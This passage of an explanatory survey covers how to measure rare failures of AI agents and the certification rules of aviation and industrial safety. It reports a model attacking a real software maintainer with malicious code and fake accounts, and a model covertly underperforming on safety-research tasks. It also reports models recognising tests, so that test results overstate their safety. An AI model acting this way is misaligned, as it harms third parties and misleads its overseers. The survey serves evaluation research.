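As an invented example, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has p = 1 in 10,000, the tenth riskiest has p = 1 in a million, and the rest lie on the line between them. Then −ln p falls by a third for every tenfold increase in n.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest | Chance that it produces a bad output |
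|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (the test) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

Asking each test query once would almost certainly produce no bad output, but the same line implies a 12 percent chance of at least one bad output in 100,000 queries and a 74 percent chance in a million.

The forecast is sensitive to the few points used to make it. If the riskiest test query had a p of 1 in 100,000 instead, a line through the same two ranks would put the riskiest of 100,000 queries at about 1 in 3,000 rather than 1 in 60.

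### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote the queries, and the method used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

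Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any answers. In a smaller test, the team sampled real answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In that test, 75 percent of the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest query would produce an answer containing the keyword more than half the time.

The line can also miss a separate kind of query. Suppose 1 query in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes a bad output 90 percent likely. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2 percent chance of including such a query, while a deployment of 100,000 has an 86 percent chance. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when users adapt their queries to the model.

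In later work, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured p with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition needs. They used importance sampling, with a deliberately unsafe version of the model as the proposal. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly affect the probability of a harmful answer. For one model, rewording a request raised it from about 1 in a million to 19 percent.

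Angell and colleagues then used 30 percent of 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst risk among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were good. But the queries were 25 versions of each of 309 requests. If the team split them at random by version, as the description suggests, nearly every request appeared in both parts, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method predicts risk for new requests.

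The method needs access to the model's weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate probabilities from the model's answers alone, but they draw the prompts from an artificial distribution. They describe these probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in use.

None of these experiments involved an agent working through a long task. A single run of such a task can take hundreds of steps, so repeating each task thousands of times to measure p takes a lot of compute. The agent also has time during a run to gather clues about whether the task is real.

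### The replays of the July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated such a case in one of its own tests. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

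Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident from the moment before the model submitted the code. Long tasks exceed what a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The team added to this summary up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so nothing reached the internet. The team ran each of ten models 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification.

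Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the team asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the count to 3 runs in 25, though the true rate could still be 28 percent. Several other models also attacked in situations where they had answered that an attack would cause harm. Jones and colleagues had tested for misaligned actions with multiple-choice questions, and these replays are a good reason not to treat answers to such questions as a measure of what an agent will do.

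Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never continued the attack. But its reasoning more often included the suggestion that the run might be an alignment test, which checks whether a model keeps to its intended goals and limits. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain the improvement.

They then built 100 new simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

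| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |

For Opus 5.5, the zero-failure bound is 1 percent, or 3 percent if the three runs of each exercise always have the same outcome. Either figure applies only to runs like these, in which the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 2 percent of runs, and later Anthropic models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment.

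The zero result for GPT-5.5 may not hold where attacking is easier, because the reasons the model gave for stopping were mainly practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the exercise.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse in it than in use, because the model might attack a target it treats as fictional but leave a real one alone. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated. This is no reason to dismiss the result, because in the original incident Mythos 5 called a real person simulated and attacked anyway.

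OpenAI reached a more favourable view of Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas in UK AISI's exercises it attacked more than four times as often as Sol. Both results could be correct, since OpenAI's tasks came from everyday work and UK AISI's were hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed. Without an agreed operational profile, neither result gives the agent's overall failure rate.

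### The same task under two descriptions

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which measured how much a task's description affects an agent's work. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, OpenAI prepared pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like AI safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. OpenAI used a hidden checklist to measure how much of each task the agent completed.

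*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes the report as finding that Astra completed about 10 percent of the checklist under the safety description and about 16 percent under the other. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap. Telling Astra to be careful widened its gap by half.

Open refusals explain little of this gap. IT之家 reports that it was 5 percentage points after OpenAI removed the runs in which Astra refused, and 4.7 after it also removed those whose reasoning stated an intention to withhold help. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. This suggests that the gap is linked to such doubts but does not prove that they caused it, because removing those runs may also have removed the tasks on which the two descriptions differed most. The gap grew from almost nothing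 to 6 points during RL training. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and considered excessive caution the simplest explanation.

The experiment shows that an agent's results can depend on wording that has no bearing on the technical problem. A test score may therefore be wrong for real work that is worded differently, even if the coding problems are identical. Both versions were tests, so the experiment does not compare testing with use.

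### Why a larger sample does not help

An assessor who tested Astra on a million independent checklist items under the capability description would measure its completion rate to within about 0.07 percentage points. The result would still overstate Astra's completion rate for safety research by 6 percentage points.

Recognition of tests causes the same kind of error. Let w be the share of test runs in which the model recognises a test, r its failure rate in those runs, and u its failure rate in the others. The test then measures

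w·r + (1 − w)·u.

Suppose that a model recognises 90 percent of tests and never fails in those, but fails in 2 percent of the runs it takes for real. The measured failure rate is then 0.2 percent. If the model mistakes 5 percent of real tasks for tests, its failure rate in use is 1.9 percent. Going from 10,000 test runs to a million would narrow the margin of error from 0.09 to 0.009 percentage points, but the estimate would still be about 0.2 percent. If the model recognises every test, the results contain no information about how often it fails in runs it takes for real.

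The simulation gap for cars and drones also makes test behaviour differ from use, but it comes from mistakes in the simulator. With a language-model agent, the difference would remain even if the simulated tools returned exactly the right results, as long as some other clue revealed the test to the agent. Tail extrapolation is also affected by this error because it fits the line to probabilities measured in tests.

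An assessor could try to keep only the runs in which the model did not recognise a test. With 300 failure-free runs and 90 percent recognition, that leaves 30 runs, and the upper bound on u is 9.5 percent. But recognition may leave no trace in the written reasoning. Mythos 5 mentioned an alignment test in 2 percent of runs, yet when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45 percent of the time. The runs kept may also differ from real work in other ways, such as being shorter.

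### Tests that resemble use

One remedy is to build the test from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after the release the team applied the same graders to real traffic.

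To see whether such tests are recognisable, the team gave transcripts to a separate copy of a model and asked whether each came from a test. The copy classified at least 98.9 percent of conventional test runs as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. The rate for the simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

The forecasts were useful but not precise. They got the direction right 84 percent of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half. Across all 20 kinds, they were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The worst forecast was 21 times too low. The team predicted that a model would use its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but found this in 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences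 between the test software and the real service, which engineers can probably reduce.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change files, databases and websites. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools and gave it the original code, records of earlier tool responses and read-only network access. When a second model had to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated, it was wrong 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

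This is encouraging, but far too weak to support a claim about rare failures. If the two kinds of run differ by a total probability δ, a perfect judge would pick the real one at least (1 + δ)/2 of the time. Showing that δ is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 270 million comparisons, even if the judge performed exactly at chance. It would also require a perfect judge, and the model under test may notice clues that the judge misses. According to the OpenAI system card discussed in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, so a later model may recognise a test that an earlier one mistook for real work.

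### Measuring failures in use

Counting failures in real work avoids the need for a test that imitates it. OpenAI searched the records of its employees' use of Astra for tasks in which the reasoning contained an explicit decision to give less help without telling the user. IT之家 reports a rate of 0.25 percent for safety research and 0.11 percent for ordinary capability research. These rates leave out any case in which the reasoning does not mention the decision. Measuring how much work the agent completed would catch more cases, but it would first require establishing how much the agent could have done.

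Under the usual conditions for the zero-failure bound, a million real tasks without a serious failure would support an upper limit of 3 serious failures per million tasks. A developer could start with a small group of users and low-stakes tasks, but the result would not automatically apply to riskier work. Results from simulated conversations also do not automatically apply when a new model comes with new tools, because the old conversations contain no requests that use them.

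## Certification rules and proposals for numerical guarantees

Developers of language-model agents largely choose their own safety tests, whereas aircraft manufacturers have to satisfy a regulator. The rules for aviation and for industrial safety systems contain explicit failure rates, but developers in these fields do not normally have to measure those rates for software. Most of the new aviation rules for machine learning leave out RL for now.

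### The numbers in existing rules

Aviation rules limit the probability of failure conditions, which are the effects of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it. A major condition significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload. A hazardous one can seriously injure or kill a few people, and a catastrophic one usually destroys the aircraft and kills many. The European rules for large aeroplanes, as summarised by Sassofia (2024), limit catastrophic conditions to an average of one in a billion per flight hour. In the US, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* covers how to calculate this average.

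The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the figure of one in a billion hours as each failure condition's equal share of a limit for the whole aircraft. All the systems of an aircraft together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours, and a typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, all at their individual limits, would reach three times the overall limit.

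The electronics standard IEC 61508 sets limits for safety functions, such as stopping a press when someone reaches into it, at four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously or often, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. For one that is rarely needed, each level limits the probability that it fails when needed, from 1 in 10 at level 1 to 1 in 10,000 at level 4. The table compares the hourly limits with those in aviation and gives the failure-free hours needed to demonstrate each limit with 99 percent confidence, using the zero-failure bound.

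| Highest tolerable rate per hour | IEC 61508 level | Aviation failure condition and usual development level | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | Major, Level C | 460,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | – | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 3 | Hazardous, Level B | 46 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 4 | – | 460 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | – | Catastrophic, Level A | 4.6 billion |

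### Why software gets a level instead of a failure rate

Engineers can predict how often a pump or a circuit board will break from the records of similar parts. Software fails because of design errors, not wear, and every copy contains those errors from the start. Nobody knows how many remain in a finished program, and at the strictest safety levels, testing cannot establish how often the program will fail.

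For development errors, regulators look at how the developers worked. In reply to an objection from Airbus, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explained that for such errors it translates the objective "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process, such as Level A.

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, lists objectives for each software level. At Level A, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and test that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Much of this work is checked by people who didn't produce it. The standard warns against treating a level as a failure rate. A calculated failure probability of one in a billion for a flight-control system therefore normally covers hardware faults, while the argument about software errors depends on how the software was developed and checked.

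Under IEC 61508, engineers likewise calculate the rate of random hardware failures, but for software they follow lists of recommended techniques that grow stricter with each safety integrity level. An annex also describes a statistical argument for software with a long operating history, which uses the same arithmetic as the table.

Neural networks weaken the process argument partly because reviewers cannot tell what each weight is for. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that code coverage, which normally reveals untested parts of a program, also loses its value. Every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage.

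### Where the rules for machine learning stand

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a process for learned components in aviation, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. Its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limit the first issue to assurance levels no higher than C and to models that developers train offline by supervised learning and then leave unchanged. The committee has left RL to the second issue. It aimed to publish the first in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page later listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for RL is due by 30 June 2027.

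An RL policy falls outside the first issue of EASA's guidance even if its weights are frozen before use, because the scope also depends on how the model learned. There are also practical reasons to treat RL separately. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA asks developers to check that their data is complete, accurate and correctly labelled, and to bound numerically how well the model will perform on new data. An RL policy has no fixed, labelled dataset to check, so developers would need something like the plans in AMLAS-RL instead.

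The limit to Level C may be less restrictive than it looks. Under the guidelines for aircraft systems, a function that could contribute to a catastrophe can have a lower development level if an independent part developed to Level A would also have to fail for that to happen. A learned policy behind a run-time monitor could then qualify for Level C. The corresponding limit of 1 in 100,000 per hour can also be tested. A hundred simulators running in real time would produce 460,000 hours in just over six months, though the result would depend on the simulators' accuracy.

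EASA has moved further on RL in its guidance than in its rulemaking. It published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA intends to add RL later (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). Comments closed in March 2026. EASA had not published its responses by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

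In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the third issue of its AI concept paper, which does address RL. The draft also covers "advanced automation", which EASA describes as systems that may operate with limited or no human intervention in real time. Consultation on the draft ended on 12 August. A concept paper guides early applicants but is not a regulation. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for EASA's rulemaking, relies on the second issue.

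The FAA decides case by case how machine-learning systems can show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to do this for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. Because the pilot makes the decision, the network needed only Level D, the lowest design assurance level with any requirements. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which no longer change, from "learning" ones, and will start with learned systems. A frozen RL policy seems to count as learned, so the FAA's approach does not obviously exclude it, but an applicant would have to negotiate the required evidence.

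Outside aviation, the 2010 edition of the functional safety standard IEC 61508 mentions AI mainly as a technique for correcting faults, and advises against it at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. ISO and IEC published broader advice in 2024 as a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts applications by how much the AI can affect a safety function and by whether existing methods can assure the technology. The classes range from applications where developers can follow existing standards to those where no known set of methods is sufficient. They do not depend on the training method, so the report covers RL in principle but has no separate procedure for it. ISO and IEC also began work on a specification, TS 22440, to turn such advice into requirements.

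The EU AI Act covers reinforcement learning because its definition of an AI system does not depend on how the system learned. For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, documentation, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. It requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but sets no maximum failure probability. A July 2026 amendment postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

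Most of these duties do not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 of the Act requires EU lawmakers to take them into account when writing aviation rules, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response.

### A proposal to test against a public limit

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage process to supply the missing numerical limit. First, a public authority sets a tolerable failure probability δ and a range ε of disturbances that the system must handle, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer then runs a statistical test that produces an upper bound on the true failure rate, and the system passes if this bound is no higher than δ. After a significant update, the developer repeats the test against the same limit.

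This keeps the political decision about acceptable risk separate from the measurement, and a company cannot choose the limit after seeing its results. The test also requires no access to the model's weights. Levy and Perl compare the limit to aviation's one in a billion. But aviation regulators do not ask anyone to demonstrate that rate for software by testing, so the comparison is no evidence that such a test is possible.

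Their example is a neural network that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake, with δ set at one in a billion per hour. The regulator divides this limit among several kinds of disturbance:

Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ,

where ωᵢ is how often disturbance i occurs. The example has three disturbances: glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. If glare on a scratched lens is much worse than either alone, the regulator has to add it as a fourth.

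To test the network, the developer selects images that the network classifies correctly. The program RoMA makes many disturbed copies of each image and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If these confidence values follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA calculates how often a disturbance would push the confidence in a wrong answer over a threshold. A second program, gRoMA, averages the results over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error.

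Levy and Perl present no measured results for the brake, and their procedure, as described, would not show that it meets their hourly limit, because the test gives a probability per image. A camera that records 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If an error on a single image could cause a failure, and such errors were independent, the probability of error per image would have to be below about 1 in 100 trillion to meet the limit. A real brake might combine several images before acting, which would help, but the developer would have to model how errors in successive images are related.

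The test also leaves out every image that the network gets wrong without a disturbance. If the network misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in clear conditions, and disturbances never change a correct answer, the measured failure rate is zero because the test excludes all the missed pedestrians.

RoMA's assumption of a normal distribution is also hard to check for very rare failures. In a normal distribution, a value with a one-in-a-billion chance of being exceeded lies six standard deviations above the average, but only about one in 1,000 samples lies more than three above it. A check on 1,000 samples therefore provides almost no evidence about the range where such rare failures occur. If 1 disturbance in 100,000 made the network fail abruptly, 1,000 samples would include no such disturbance 99 percent of the time. The samples could then fit a normal distribution, and RoMA could report a failure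 rate thousands of times too low.

In earlier experiments that Levy and Perl cite, RoMA's estimates were within 1 percent of exact results for small collision-avoidance networks, and within 0.17 percentage points for a language model. This accuracy is good for ordinary error rates, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the proposed limit.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that random samples may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the formal guarantee fails if the normal distribution does not fit. They also limit the certificate to the chosen range of disturbances.

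### How many samples one in a billion requires

By the exact bound, an assessor who wants 99 percent confidence needs

n = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 4.6 billion

independent samples without a failure. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which applies to any independent values between 0 and 1. In its usual form, the probability that the average of n such values falls short of the true average by t or more is at most

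e^(−2nt²).

Setting this to 1 percent gives n = ln(100) / (2t²). With a margin t of one in a billion, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, or 500 million times the exact figure. Even then, the system passes only if its average failure score is zero, because the margin equals the whole limit.

The difference arises because the usual form of the inequality allows for values that vary as much as possible between 0 and 1, and values vary far less when nearly all of them are close to 0. Hoeffding's 1963 paper also contains a sharper version that takes this into account and matches the exact bound when every score is zero. The table shows how long each calculation would take at 1,000 samples a second.

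| Method | Average observed failure score | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bound | 0 | 4.6 billion | 53 days |
| Hoeffding, sharper form | 1 in 10 billion | 6.9 billion | 80 days |
| Hoeffding, usual form | 0 | 2.3 billion billion | 73 million years |

Levy and Perl say that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size needed to certify a rate of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence, but they do not give the result. They warn that the inequality is conservative and may make developers abandon models that are safe enough. At this limit, the usual form of the inequality would in practice rule out every model, because even with 4.6 billion samples developers could use it to certify a rate of only about 1 in 45,000.

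Better statistics would solve the sample-size problem for independent images, but would not correct the errors in RoMA's score for each image or settle the choice of units. The proposal would work better with a less strict limit and a direct count of failures. For an RL controller, a regulator could set a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 missions, publish the operational profile, and require about 46,000 independent missions without a failure. Unlike perturbing single images, these missions would test the closed loop.

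### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to replace most of this sampling with proof. Their framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings,
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects,
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

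The proof can concern a probability. For a set W of possible world models and a tolerable risk θ, the verifier would have to show that

P(the policy violates the specification, given w) ≤ θ for every w in W.

Several methods already described have this structure on a small scale. For the docking spacecraft, the world model is the equation of motion, the specification is a maximum speed at contact, and the proof is the braking formula. For the delivery drone shields, the world model is a fully known MDP and the specification is a limit on a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the approach to much more capable AI systems, and suggest using AI to help write the models and proofs. A person or a simple program could then check a proof without trusting the AI that found it.

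The set W covers uncertainty that nobody can honestly express as a probability. In the docking example, a spacecraft approaching at 1 metre per second needed 9.6 metres to slow down. If the engineer knows only that the thrusters deliver between 80 and 100 percent of their rated power, the proof has to hold at 80 percent, and the distance rises to 12 metres. The monitor then intervenes earlier, but the proof remains valid for any thruster power in that range.

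### Whether the models can be good enough

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone will obtain strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. Proofs apply to symbols, and Dickson expects models of complicated physical processes to be at best rough approximations that hold for short periods. Even a correct model needs accurate data about starting conditions, which nobody can collect in full for a city or a human body.

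Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be useful without predicting everything. It can allow a wide range of outcomes, and the proof is valid as long as the actual outcomes stay within that range. During operation, the system can also compare the model's predictions with its observations and switch to a safe mode when they disagree.

This reply is convincing for the spacecraft, because the relevant physics is simple and an engineer can measure the thrusters. For other systems, widening the range may make it impossible to prove any guarantee, which is why Julian and Kochenderfer had to narrow it for their collision-avoidance systems. A monitor that checks the world model must also detect an error before harm occurs. It can detect a weak thruster in the first second of braking, but if the sensors cannot detect a pedestrian, their readings may not disagree with the model until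 the collision.

The specification can be wrong too. There is no obvious way to express "Do not injure anyone" in the variables of a world model, and the forest drone's tests show how easily a set of conditions can omit people. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a system with a narrow task needs only a narrow specification, which can forbid some harmless actions as a precaution. This is reasonable for a docking spacecraft, where most of the danger depends on a few distances and speeds. It helps less with an agent that can write software or send messages, because the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on who is affected.

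Both objections limit how low a failure probability a proof can support, because Littlewood and Strigini's inequality adds any doubt about the world model or the specification to the proved probability.

Some later work tries to include uncertainty about the model in the calculation. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a program that keeps a list of theories about the world and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. It shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability assigned to the true theory never falls below δ times its starting value. The program can therefore ignore any theory that has fallen below that fraction of its own starting probability, and judge a proposed action by the most pessimistic of the rest.

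If the true theory started with a probability of at least 1 in 100 and δ is 1 percent, the program has to keep every theory with a current probability of 1 in 10,000 or more. The next table gives an invented example.

| Theory | Current probability | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Calm water | 90% | 1 in a million |
| Weak current | 9.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Strong current | 0.1% | 1 in 2 |

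The average risk is about 6 in 10,000, but the cautious bound is 50 percent because the strong-current theory is still on the list. The program would block the action until further observations had made that theory about ten times less likely. With a long list of theories, a pessimistic one will often remain, so the program may block nearly everything. Finding the worst theory on a realistic list is also very hard computationally. If the true theory was never on the list, its starting probability was zero and the bound offers no protection.
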